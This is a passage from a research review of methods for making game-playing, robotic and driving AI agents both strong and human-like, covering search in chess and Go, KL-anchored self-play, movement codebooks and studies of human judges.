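As c_puct falls to 2, the agents become both stronger and more human-like. Strength and human-likeness trade off only below 2, where the agents continue to get stronger but match fewer human moves. At 0.5, they match fewer than the network does without search. Comparing the network alone with the agent at 0.5 would therefore suggest that stronger agents are less human-like, while comparing it with the agent at 1 would suggest the opposite.

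Search improves playing strength much more than it improves the match with human moves. In chess, search at c_puct = 2 adds about one percentage point of matched moves, and the agent still fails to match almost half of human moves. Its 88% win rate against the plain network corresponds to a gap of roughly 350 rating points. Some of that gap might have come from the plain network's occasional wild moves, since both sides picked moves at random according to their probabilities. But when Jacob and colleagues made both sides choose their most probable moves more often, the win rate was still 86%.

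Search also improved predictions of the full range of human moves. Jacob and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the move the person played. Lower is better, and unlike move-matching accuracy, cross-entropy reflects how well a model reproduces the spread of human choices. In chess, it was 1.440 without search, 1.418 with search at c_puct = 2, and 1.529 at c_puct = 0.5, the same pattern as before.

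Jacob and colleagues argue that strong players plan ahead, so a model that never plans leaves out part of how they choose. The best search setting added 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For the 1900-rated players, the gain was larger when they had more time to think. Search added 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move, though the second figure comes from far fewer games.

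These results don't prove that people plan the way the search does. Search shifts the model towards better moves, and players with higher ratings or more time also choose better moves, whether by planning or by other means, such as recognising good moves from experience. In either case, the network predicts strong players' moves more accurately when search checks its predictions for mistakes.

Strength alone doesn't make a program match human moves as often as learning from people does. Jacob and colleagues also tested three versions of KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. These versions matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professional moves, compared with 57.8% for the network that learned from people.

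### Diplomacy and Hanabi

In chess and Go, two players have opposed interests and neither has to cooperate. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so a player who wants support has to guess what the others will do. Jacob and colleagues tested two agents trained by reinforcement learning in the version without conversation. The agent trained from scratch matched only 29.1% of human orders, and the one that started from a policy learned from people matched only 37.8%. Starting from human play evidently isn't enough to make an agent play like people if nothing in later training keeps it close to that policy.

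Jacob and colleagues' own agent used a human-trained network to pick out likely orders for each player, then searched for a good response, with a KL penalty of strength λ for departing from the network's predictions. One copy played against six copies of the plain imitator, so an agent no better than the imitator would average 14.3% of the points. At λ = 0.1, the agent matched human orders about as often as the imitator and averaged 21.1%. Jacob and colleagues describe this as 1.4 times the imitator's score, though the figures give nearly 1.5. At λ = 0.001, the agent averaged 52.7%, compared with about 46% for the same kind of search without a penalty. They put its advantage over unpenalised search at about 5% in score and 6% in matched orders.

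In chess, weakening the pull towards human play always made the agent stronger, while its human-likeness rose and then fell. In Diplomacy, by contrast, the agent's score rose and then fell as the pull weakened, and its match with human orders never clearly exceeded the imitator's. In both games, an agent with some pull towards human play did better on both measures than an agent at one of the extremes, which was pure imitation in chess and pure search in Diplomacy.

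The right amount of pull also depends on the opposition. In a second test, Jacob and colleagues filled each seat at random from a pool of eight agents, some of them much stronger than the imitator. The agent with λ = 0.1, which played most like people, scored 15.6%, while an agent that searched without a penalty scored 36.8%. When λ was 0.001, the agent with the penalty scored 32.9% and the one without it scored 31.3%. Staying as human-like as the imitator therefore greatly reduced the score against strong opponents, and a lighter pull improved it only slightly.

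Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints so that the team can play its cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The hints rely on conventions, since a hint about a card often also suggests what to do with it. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 two-player games, and it matched 63.6% of human moves. Search without a penalty matched 25.3%.

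A team of two copies of the imitator averaged 8.8 points. Two searching agents with λ = 10 averaged 15.2 and matched human moves as often as the imitator did. With λ = 0.5, they averaged 23.1 and matched 56.0% of human moves. Removing the penalty lowered the average to 20.2, so beyond a certain point, less human-like agents also scored lower.

The penalty helped by making the agents more predictable to each other. Each agent planned on the assumption that its partner would play like the imitator. When both searched without a penalty, both played differently from the imitator, so each misjudged the other. The penalty kept their play close enough to the imitator's for their plans to work.

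However, the imitator's low score makes the improvement look larger than it is. The imitator scored low largely because it sometimes picked an unlikely and disastrous move. When it always played its most probable move instead, it averaged 19.7 points, and two such agents with search at λ = 10 averaged 22.0. Unpenalised search also scored lower partly because the agents used a learned and imperfect estimate of their hidden cards.

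### Newer models of human players

The original Maia networks worked separately, so their predictions could be inconsistent across rating levels. For example, they might predict that 1300-rated players would find a good move, 1400-rated players would blunder and 1500-rated players would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings into account. The probability this network assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Across three skill groups, it matched an average of 53.3% of human moves, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia network, 44.5% for the best version of Leela and 40.4% for the best version of Stockfish.

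*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a chess model trained on 91 million games. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. It also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. On a separate test set, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, and the Maia networks matched 51.6%. GPT-3.5, a general language model that as far as the researchers knew had no special training in chess, matched 53.7%.

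Zhang and colleagues then gave Allie, which had learned only from human games, a search whose length depended on how long it predicted a person would think. They put several versions online, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against Allie and Maia. Against opponents rated about 2500, a level associated with grandmasters, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136. Its performance rating rose to 2318 with the same amount of search on every move, and to 2528 with search adapted to human thinking time.

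Search made Allie almost 400 points stronger against these opponents but raised its overall match with human moves by only 0.2 percentage points, to 55.9%. It improved the match only for players rated 2300 and above. Two agents can match human moves about equally well and still get very different results, because a few bad moves can decide a game. Results are also part of behaviour, so an agent that is supposed to imitate grandmasters but regularly loses to them fails to imitate them in an important way.

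Later work weakened the case for using search to model most players. Maia-3, with which Monroe and colleagues reached 57.1% on Allie's test set, doesn't look ahead. Even a version with 5 million parameters, one-seventieth as many as Allie, reached 55.4% on the same set. Much of Maia-3's advantage over Maia-2 seems to come from seeing the last few positions as well as the current one, because players' recent moves reveal their plans.

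Monroe and colleagues also used the same network design in Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points. They conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. But Maia-3 learned from human games and the Leela network learned from engine games, so they are separate agents. The result shows that one design suits both purposes, without showing that one agent can fulfil both at once.

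Search still seems to help predict the moves of the strongest players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigned the highest probabilities, then trained a small network to adjust those probabilities based on the evaluations. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of matched moves from 60.1% to 66.1%, even though Stockfish alone is a poor model of human play.

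Carlson found almost no benefit for players rated below 2800, but most of those games came without engine evaluations, so that comparison is not very informative. A better test used two copies of the network that differed only in whether they received the evaluations. The evaluations reduced prediction error by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6% for those rated above 3000. They helped most when Maia-3's first choice contained a tactical mistake that the player avoided. This supports the idea that top players calculate, but the test measured prediction and did not measure how strongly the combined model plays.

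Some of the players recorded as human may have been using engines. Accounts labelled as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied at least 76% of the original data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players in the test at that level, but any undetected cheats would still make the engine's advice seem a better predictor of human moves than it is. In Go, search evidence did not improve predictions of amateurs' moves, but it reduced the error for professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014–15, before engine study became common, and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The small difference between the periods suggests that professionals weren't just repeating moves they had learned from engines.

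### What a missed match can mean

Move matching counts an agent's move as a miss whenever it differs from the person's, whether a third of players would have chosen it or nobody would have considered it. Since people's own choices vary, many misses must be moves that other players would have made. In the tests by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, the strongest Leela matched at most 46% of the moves people played, but it agreed with the Maia network for 1900-rated club players 63% of the time. Its play was therefore closer to typical human play than the 46% figure suggests. Leela agreed less often, 47% of the time, with the deepest Stockfish, another very strong engine.

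An agent's move may differ from the recorded human move and still be easy to understand. A player may overlook a winning sacrifice but see the point as soon as the engine plays it. An agent may also play the expected move as part of a plan that nobody would guess, and surprise people three moves later. To find out whether people understand an agent's moves, researchers would have to show them the moves and ask, which these comparisons don't involve.

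Matching also weights every position equally. Many moves are nearly forced, such as recapturing a piece, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that all the models did better when one move was clearly best. Some people who played Allie complained that it blundered late in the game, although it matched human moves most often there. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their judgement. But both observations can be true if an agent finds all the obvious moves in an endgame and then throws away a won position with one odd move.

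Finally, the test only uses positions that people reached. An agent playing its own game can reach positions that rarely occur in human games, and its match rate doesn't measure how it will behave there. This is a particular problem for strong agents, because the more often they depart from human play, the less their games resemble the ones used to test them.

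## Training agents to be both successful and human-like

A chess program chooses from the same few dozen legal moves as a human player, but an agent that controls a hand or a car can reach its goal in far more ways. If it is trained only to succeed, it often learns methods that no person would use. Designers can penalise odd habits, restrict the agent to movements learned from people, or train its policy to stay close to recorded human behaviour.

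### Penalising odd habits

The simplest remedy is to set a hard limit on the behaviour. AlphaStar sometimes reached 900 or 1,500 actions per minute, while people manage at most about 600, so its developers capped the rate. Other behaviours are harder to limit because they are sometimes useful. Agents in 3D games often jerk from side to side or spin on the spot, which helps them search for targets and doesn't tire them as it would a person.

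In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) penalised agents for shaking and spinning. The shaking penalty is the number of times the agent switched between turning left and turning right in its last eight actions, ignoring pauses, divided by seven, the most switches possible. The spinning penalty is 1 each time the agent turns a full circle.

The difficulty is deciding how much to charge. Designers usually set a ceiling on unwanted behaviour and maximise the score beneath it, but then they have to know in advance how much of the behaviour the game requires. Ho and colleagues turned the problem round:

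minimise J_c(π) subject to J_v(π) ≥ V_th

Here J_c is the expected total cost of shaking and spinning, J_v is the expected score, and V_th is a floor on the score. The suggested floor is 80% of the best score an agent achieves without penalties, so the method allows some loss of score from the start.

In training, the agent receives its usual reward minus Λ times the cost at each step, where

Λ = W / (1 + exp(−(V_avg − V_th)/h))

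W is the largest possible weight, V_avg is the average score over the last ten games, and h controls how gradually the weight changes. Suppose the floor is 80 and h is 5. While the agent averages 60, the weight is only 2% of its maximum, so the agent can learn to play in whatever way works. The weight reaches 50% when the average is 80 and 88% when it is 90. If the penalty lowers the score, the weight falls again. This makes a score far below the floor less likely but still possible.

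In *Banana Collector*, a game in which agents gain a point for each yellow banana and lose one for each blue banana, the unpenalised agent scored highest. The agent with the adaptive penalty scored slightly less, almost stopped spinning and shook much less. The agent with a constant penalty scored clearly worst. It hardly shook but spun about as much as the unpenalised agent. All three agents outscored the eight people who played for comparison.

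Ho and colleagues also tested agents on four games from DMLab-30, a set of 3D environments made by DeepMind. In a collecting game and a puzzle with keys and coloured doors, the adaptive penalty almost eliminated shaking and spinning, and scores stayed close to those of the unpenalised agent. In laser tag there was less to correct, because the unpenalised agent mostly stopped shaking and spinning as it improved.

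The exception was a maze in which the agent has to find a hidden platform. Turning to look around is useful there, so when the agent's score rose and triggered a heavier penalty, it looked around less and its score fell again. It finished with a lower score than the unpenalised agent. A penalty therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly when a habit serves little purpose, but much more when the habit helps with the task. It also removes only the habits that designers think to list. The tests counted shaking and spinning but did not include people's judgements of whether the agents looked human.

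### Building a codebook of human movements

The simulated hand in the door-opening experiments has 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, so listing every odd way to use it would be hopeless. Guo and colleagues instead specified what the hand may do, using a method called Macro Action Quantization (MAQ).

MAQ first cuts the human recordings into overlapping stretches of, for example, nine consecutive motor commands. It stores each stretch with the state in which it began, such as the positions of the hand and the door.

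Next, MAQ compresses these stretches. A neural network called the encoder turns each stretch and its starting state into a list of numbers, e. The program replaces e with the nearest entry, e_k, in a small codebook. A second network, the decoder, receives e_k and the starting state and tries to reproduce the original commands. Training minimises

‖m − m̃‖² + ‖sg(e) − e_k‖² + 0.25 · ‖e − sg(e_k)‖²

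where m is the recorded stretch and m̃ is the reconstruction. The symbol sg means that training treats the value in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, the second moves each codebook entry towards the stretches it represents, and the third keeps the encoder's output close to the entries.

Finally, the agent learns the task by reinforcement learning, choosing only which codebook entry to use. The decoder turns that entry into nine commands suited to the current state, and the hand carries out all nine before the agent chooses again. The task reward stays the same, and the method works with various learning algorithms.

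The restriction applies to each stretch separately, so an agent could still join human-like stretches in an order that no person would use. The decoder also has to extrapolate if the hand reaches a position that isn't in the recordings. Longer stretches leave less room for strange combinations. Guo and colleagues found that with RLPD, one of the learning algorithms, average success rose from 25% with single commands to 52% with stretches of nine, while the similarity score rose from 0.46 to 0.56. The overall mix of commands, ignoring their order, was equally close to people's at both lengths, so the agent that chose single commands apparently used the right ones but combined them badly.

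Luqman and colleagues added a second, finer codebook. Their version, HiMAQ, matches the encoder's output to the nearest fine entry, then matches that entry to the nearest coarse one. They used 8 or 16 coarse entries, depending on the learning algorithm, and two to four times as many fine ones. During reinforcement learning, the agent picks a fine entry but the decoder receives only the corresponding coarse one, so the finer codebook doesn't give the agent more movements to choose from in a given state.

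The benefit seems to come largely from how the agent learns to choose codebook entries. With RLPD, HiMAQ agents that picked coarse entries directly succeeded 51% of the time, about the same as with MAQ, while those that picked fine entries succeeded 61% of the time with the same codebooks and decoder. Longer stretches eventually stopped helping, and success fell to 56% with stretches of 12 commands, perhaps because the hand cannot react until it finishes a stretch.

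### Which agents gained and which lost

Both teams tested three learning algorithms on four tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, turning a pen in the hand and moving a ball. SAC learns only by trial and error, IQL learns from recordings before practising, and RLPD learns from recordings and its own attempts together. RLPD, which produced the agent that opened the door with the back of its hand, was much stronger than the other two when unrestricted. The table gives average success over the four tasks, followed by the similarity score.

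| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted | MAQ | HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 14% (0.21) | 39% (0.64) | 68% (0.67) |
| SAC | 19% (−0.49) | 28% (0.56) | 32% (0.63) |
| RLPD | 68% (0.10) | 52% (0.56) | 61% (0.62) |

Guo and colleagues first say that MAQ raises success rates, and later that it improves similarity "without significantly sacrificing task success rate". Average success did rise for IQL and SAC, which fits the argument that a short list of sensible movements helps agents that search badly. But it fell by 16 percentage points for RLPD. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the hammering task, where RLPD's success fell from 100% to 56%.

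HiMAQ raised RLPD's hammering success only to 62%. On the other three tasks it equalled or beat unrestricted RLPD, with 96% against 96% on the door, 64% against 62% on the pen and 23% against 14% on the ball, so its remaining deficit comes entirely from hammering. Human movements can evidently drive the nail, because all 25 recordings show successful attempts. The method may be at fault, either because the codebook loses some detail that hammering needs or because the agent has not learned to combine the movements well.

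Hammering also accounts for about three-quarters of IQL's improvement from MAQ to HiMAQ. IQL's success on that task rose from 0% to 87% when the fine codebook had four times as many entries as the coarse one, but only to 27% when it had twice as many. Luqman and colleagues tried three fine codebook sizes with each algorithm and reported the best. With RLPD and with SAC, two of the three sizes gave lower average success than MAQ, so HiMAQ's advantage with those algorithms depends on the choice of size.

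The averages also come from three training runs per agent, and results sometimes varied widely between runs. SAC with MAQ opened the door 56% of the time, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. RLPD with MAQ had a standard deviation of 37 points on hammering. With this much variation, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

A high similarity score didn't guarantee competence either. On hammering, IQL with MAQ scored 0.64 for similarity to human movements but never completed the task.

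### Could judges tell the difference?

Luqman and colleagues repeated the two-choice test that Guo and colleagues had run, this time with 22 judges. The table shows how often the judges in each study mistook the agent for the person.

| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted, first study | Unrestricted, second study | MAQ, first study | MAQ, second study | HiMAQ, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
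| IQL | 13% | 13% | 32% | 32% | 38% |
| SAC | 19% | 18% | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| RLPD | 24% | 25% | 39% | 37% | 43% |

The two groups of judges agreed closely, which is good evidence that MAQ makes the agents look more human. The difference between MAQ and HiMAQ is less certain. In the second study, each judge answered 24 questions covering ten agents, which gives about 53 answers per agent across all judges. The six-point gap between the two RLPD agents is therefore about three answers. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs more judges and formal significance tests.

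The difference between succeeding and looking human was clearest on the door task. Unrestricted SAC opened the door 43% of the time but fooled almost none of the judges. Judges also criticized the unrestricted RLPD agent, and one complained that it was "glitching its hand through the door handle" instead of grabbing it. All the agents were most convincing when turning a pen, and judges often found nothing to distinguish them from people.

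The second study also supports the earlier caution about ranking tests. Luqman and colleagues left out the clumsy agents and ranked only people, MAQ agents and HiMAQ agents. RLPD with MAQ won 48% of its comparisons, although it had almost matched people in the first study's ranking. The best HiMAQ agent won 54% and people won 71%.

Even these figures come from the agents' best attempts. For each agent and task, Luqman and colleagues generated 25 attempts, ranked them by a mixture of success and human-likeness, and drew the clips from the top five. They treated every agent the same way, but an agent that succeeds once in five attempts could still appear only in successful clips, and the judges would not know how often it fails.

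The human recordings were imperfect too. One judge mistook a human recording for a machine's because the hand overshot its target and had to be corrected twice. This clumsiness probably came from the remote controls, and an agent that copied such recordings perfectly would also copy the clumsiness.

### Pulling drivers towards human data

A codebook suits a hand working alone, but on a road the right action also depends on what other drivers expect. For example, two copies of an agent may pass alarmingly close to each other because each can rely on the other to react as it would itself. Developers can add reward terms for distance, speed and lane-keeping until the driving looks normal, but this takes a lot of tuning. A penalty for departing from human driving data may achieve the same result with less work.

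Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, tested this in a simulator built from nine-second traffic recordings made by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They first trained an anchor policy to imitate the driving in 200 of the recordings, which total 30 minutes. They then trained agents by self-play to reach a destination, with a small penalty for KL divergence from the anchor policy. An agent received a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, and was removed from the scene if it crashed or left the road.

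The agents were tested in two ways on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the agent drove all the vehicles. In the other, the agent drove one vehicle and the rest repeated their recorded movements.

| Agent | Arrives, among copies | Collides, among copies | Arrives, among recorded drivers | Collides, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human driving | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
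| Plain self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human anchor | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The two self-play agents did about equally well when driving among copies of themselves, but the anchor nearly halved collisions when they drove among recorded human drivers. The corridor example showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. On the training scenes, the anchored agent also stayed about 60% closer to the paths people had taken, but reached its destination about one percentage point less often.

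The benefit was greatest where vehicles' paths crossed. In the training scenes, plain self-play agents with at least one crossing path collided 40–65% of the time when they met recorded drivers. The anchored agents' collision rate was only about 5–8 percentage points higher with recorded drivers than with copies of themselves. More than 70% of vehicles had no crossing path, so the overall averages understate the difference.

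### How good the human data has to be

The anchored agent did far better than the clone it was pulled towards. The clone did badly partly because its training data was poor. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer the drivers' steering and acceleration from their recorded positions, and replaying the inferred actions took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time. Anchored agents left the road in only 2–4% of cases on the training scenes, so reinforcement learning corrected many of the errors, but not all. When driving among recorded drivers in new scenes, the anchored agent left the road 9.3% of the time, compared with 7.0% for plain self-play.

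Using a better model of human driving as the anchor helps up to a point. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a large model that sees the whole traffic scene to guide much smaller agents that see only their surroundings. They measured realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated speeds, distances between vehicles and positions on the road with recordings. Plain self-play scored 0.710, Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method scored 0.716 and the new agents scored 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly. With a weaker guide that itself scored 0.636, the new agents still scored 0.732.

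They also compared two ways of using the guide. Rewarding an agent for actions to which the guide gave a high probability did not improve realism, which was 0.69 with the reward and 0.70 without it. A KL penalty raised it to 0.73. The reward favours the most common action, as move-matching accuracy does, so it discourages variety. The KL penalty takes the whole spread of human choices into account.

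### What human-like driving costs

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with far more practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The reward now included a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The table compares plain self-play, self-play anchored to 30 minutes of human driving, and an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. All three drove among recorded road users.

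| Measure | Plain self-play | Self-play with human anchor | Imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives without incident | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| Causes a collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Leaves the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The imitation model was the most realistic and the worst at completing trips, though it was trained to stay close to recorded traffic rather than to reach a destination. The anchor made self-play more realistic and cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But the agent left the road more often, so the share of trips without incident barely changed.

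The remaining collisions were also milder, which a count of successful trips doesn't show. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the vehicle's speed, since larger changes are more likely to injure people. In 10,000 scenes, plain self-play agents caused about 50 collisions with a change of more than 15 miles per hour, while anchored agents caused about one.

The count also doesn't measure speed. Anchored agents averaged 64 steps (6.4 seconds) to finish, while plain self-play agents averaged 38. Training reduces the value of a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. Human-like driving therefore lowered the score that the agents were originally trained to maximise. Most passengers would probably accept a slower trip for fewer serious crashes, and if so, the discount didn't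 reflect their preferences well.

Thirty minutes of data was close to the minimum needed. With ten minutes, the share of trips without incident fell to 94.1% and total collisions rose above the level for plain self-play, although the agent itself caused fewer. Three hours gave 97.3% and 30 hours gave 97.6%, so most of the benefit came from a small amount of data.

The anchor's benefit, measured in percentage points, also shrank as the agents trained on more varied roads. Cornelisse and colleagues compared agents on the 200 test scenes in which vehicles' paths crossed most often. Agents trained on only ten scenes caused collisions 46% of the time without an anchor and 35% with one. After training on 50,000 scenes, the figures were 4.9% and 2.6%, so the anchor still prevented about half of the collisions. The imitation model caused collisions in 2.7% of the same scenes, so the anchored agent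 was hardly any safer in difficult traffic.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the recorded drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the agent. A slow agent may be hit from behind by a car whose real driver would have stopped. This may be why collisions that the agent didn't cause rose from about 0.6% with plain self-play to 1.3% with the anchor. The realism benchmark can also give a low score to safe driving that differs from the recording. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which their agent continued safely along the road but scored low for position because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

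Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among simulated drivers that follow simple rules and brake to keep a safe gap. On the 200 difficult scenes, 89.3% of plain self-play agents and 89.0% of anchored agents arrived without incident, compared with 90.8% and 93.1% among recorded road users. Learning human conventions seems to help most when the other drivers follow them.

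## What people judge to be human-like and what they can predict

People who meet an agent judge it by watching what it does, not by measuring its distance from human recordings. They may think that it moves like a person or that they know what it will do next. They act on these impressions, and either can be wrong.

### Telling players from agents in a video game

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, recruited 60 judges through their company's mailing lists. Each judge watched ten pairs of short videos in which a game character ran across a large 3D map to a target. Six pairs compared a human player with an agent, and four compared two agents. For each pair, the judges picked the video they thought was more likely to show a human.

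Both agents had learned to reach the target reliably. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Devlin and colleagues expected the hybrid agent to look more human because its information was closer to what a player sees.

Half of the judges compared people with the hybrid agent and picked the human 84% of the time. The other half compared people with the symbolic agent and picked the human 77% of the time. When the two agents appeared side by side, judges usually thought the hybrid one was more human-like, even though it was, if anything, easier to tell from a real person.

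The group that had been comparing the hybrid agent with people preferred it to the symbolic agent 78% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group. Devlin and colleagues had matched the videos across the groups, so they suspect that judgements of human-likeness depend on what else the judges have seen.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to tell human recordings from agents' recordings. The best two used only the character's position and classified 85% of new recordings correctly. But none of the programs could reliably predict which of two agents people would find more human-like. Researchers can therefore use such a program to confirm that an agent still doesn't pass for a person, but not to judge whether its latest version is more human-like. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding agents for fooling the program, because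 the agents might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

Milani and colleagues set out to build an agent that would pass as human. They watched the earlier agents for odd habits and added small penalties for swinging the camera, hitting walls and slowing down. They also gave the new agent finer steering, with six turning angles on each side instead of three. After training, it reached the target in about 60 steps (12 seconds), as the earlier agents did, so the improvement in style did not obviously slow it down.

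The judges this time were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty compared people with the hybrid agent, 50 with the symbolic agent and 92 with the new one, and each judge saw six pairs. The median judge picked the human in five of the six pairs for both earlier agents, but in three for the new agent, the same as guessing.

However, all the judges in a group watched the same six pairs, so the result is good evidence about six clips of the new agent but weaker evidence about how it moves in general. The task was also limited to running to a target. Experience with video games didn't make judges more accurate, but Milani and colleagues expect it would in the full game, which involves fighting other players.

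The judges were about equally confident in their answers with the symbolic agent and the new one, although they were far more accurate with the symbolic agent. Its clips averaged only about eight seconds, which may have made the judges who watched them less confident than they should have been.

### What the judges looked for

Milani and colleagues also analysed 395 of the judges' explanations. The judges most often mentioned smooth movement, attention to the surroundings and whether the character seemed to know where it was going. They used the same criteria for the agent that passed as for one that failed. Judges can identify agents by their jerky movement only as long as agents move less smoothly than people.

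Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often. But accurate judges more often described the human-like character as smooth, while inaccurate judges more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

Milani and colleagues asked judges which character moved more like a human would in the real world, but some answered based on how people play video games. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were about video game play, only two were clearly about the real world, and the other 40 could have been about either. One judge thought that bumping into a wall looked human because players get distracted. Another objected that a real person who jumped from as high as the character did would be badly hurt. Designers who want realistic characters would need to listen to different judges from designers who want convincing imitations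 of players.

### A Mario agent that makes mistakes

Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023), in *Cautious Curiosity*, tried to make an agent more human-like by changing what it finds interesting. Some reinforcement-learning agents earn extra reward for reaching situations that they predicted badly, which encourages them to explore. Psychological research suggests that people are most curious about things they partly understand. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the extra reward rise with the prediction error e up to a threshold ψ, and fall after that. With their scaling factor set to 1, the reward is

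r = e if e < ψ, and r = 2ψ − e if e > ψ

If the threshold ψ is 5, an error of 3 earns 3 points, an error of 8 earns 2 and an error of 12 loses 2. The threshold rises as the agent sees more of the game. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cautious agent tended to stay on the ground, where it was more likely to run into enemies, while an ordinary curious agent often jumped onto the blocks above.

One hundred people each watched 15 one-minute videos, three for each type of player, and rated from 0 to 10 how human the player seemed. The table also shows how the players performed.

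| Player | Time used (limit 400) | Mistakes | Median rating of each video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 3.7 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Cautious agent | 65 | 4.0 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Ordinary curious agent | 58 | 1.0 | 5, 6, 4.5 |
| Agent without curiosity | 60 | 1.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Random agent | did not finish | – | 3, 4, 3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that only their agent received ratings similar to people's, and they describe all the other differences as statistically significant. But their table reports p = 0.16 both for the cautious agent against people and for the cautious agent against the agent without curiosity. The tests therefore don't establish that the cautious agent looked more human than an agent with no special reward. They also treat all 1,500 ratings as independent, although each person gave 15 of them.

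When raters thought a player was human, 44% of their reasons were about mistakes and 31% were about normal speed and reactions. When they thought it was an AI, the most common reason was that it was too fast. Another was that it ignored coins, mushrooms and enemies. Videos of real people also drew 18 comments about excessive speed and 13 about perfect skill.

The cautious agent finished the level later than the ordinary curious agent and made four times as many mistakes, which probably helped it look human. It also died early on the other levels that Zhou and colleagues tried, so it was not generally competent. In the navigation game, Milani and colleagues made their agent look more human by removing faults. Whether looking more human lowers performance in such tests seems to depend on what made the agent look artificial. Clumsy agents can become both more human-like and better at the task,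 while agents that play too well may have to play worse to look human.

### Forecasting a moon landing

Before making the moon-landing forecasts described earlier, the 119 participants in Kandul and colleagues' study, all students, tried to land the spacecraft themselves. They had 30 attempts each and succeeded only 10.5% of the time. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI agent and 20 by a human operator, each stopped after 50–75% of the flight. Participants could earn money for correct forecasts but received no feedback between them.

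The human operator usually steadied the craft over the centre and then brought it down between two flags. The AI agent tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground towards the centre. It had learned that this worked, without being told to land that way.

The students forecast about 58% of the AI landings correctly, compared with 66–68% of the human ones. About 60% of the landings succeeded, so a student who always answered "success" would have forecast the AI landings slightly better than the students did. Whether students knew who was flying made no significant difference, so the difficulty evidently came from how the agent flew rather than from prejudice about machines.

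The students didn't notice that they were worse at forecasting the AI. When asked how many forecasts they had got right, they gave similar estimates for both pilots. These estimates were roughly accurate for the AI and slightly too low for the human.

Students who were better at landing the craft were more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. For each additional ten percentage points in landing success rate, students' estimates of their own forecasting accuracy were about two points higher. Teaching supervisors to do a task themselves might therefore increase their confidence in their forecasts without improving accuracy, but Kandul and colleagues didn't train some students more than others to test this.

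Kandul and colleagues attribute the difference in predictability between the human and AI pilots to their different strategies. But the AI's strategy may also have kept the outcome uncertain for longer, since a craft can still miss its target at the end of a slide. In that case, a person who flew the same way would have been just as hard to predict. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a human and an AI that land the same way.

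### When clear motion and expected motion differ

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) applied the distinction between predictability and legibility to robot arms. A reaching movement is predictable if it follows the path that someone who knows the target would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the target can quickly infer it from the movement. The experiments supported the prediction that the two can conflict.

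Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. The robot is reaching for the cup on the right. Someone who knows this expects an efficient movement, so the most predictable path is a straight line. But the hand moves mostly forwards along that line, so to someone who doesn't know the goal, it could be heading for either cup.

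In later work, Dragan and her co-authors used a model in which the observer assumes that the robot is trying to be efficient. After the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer gives to target G is

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

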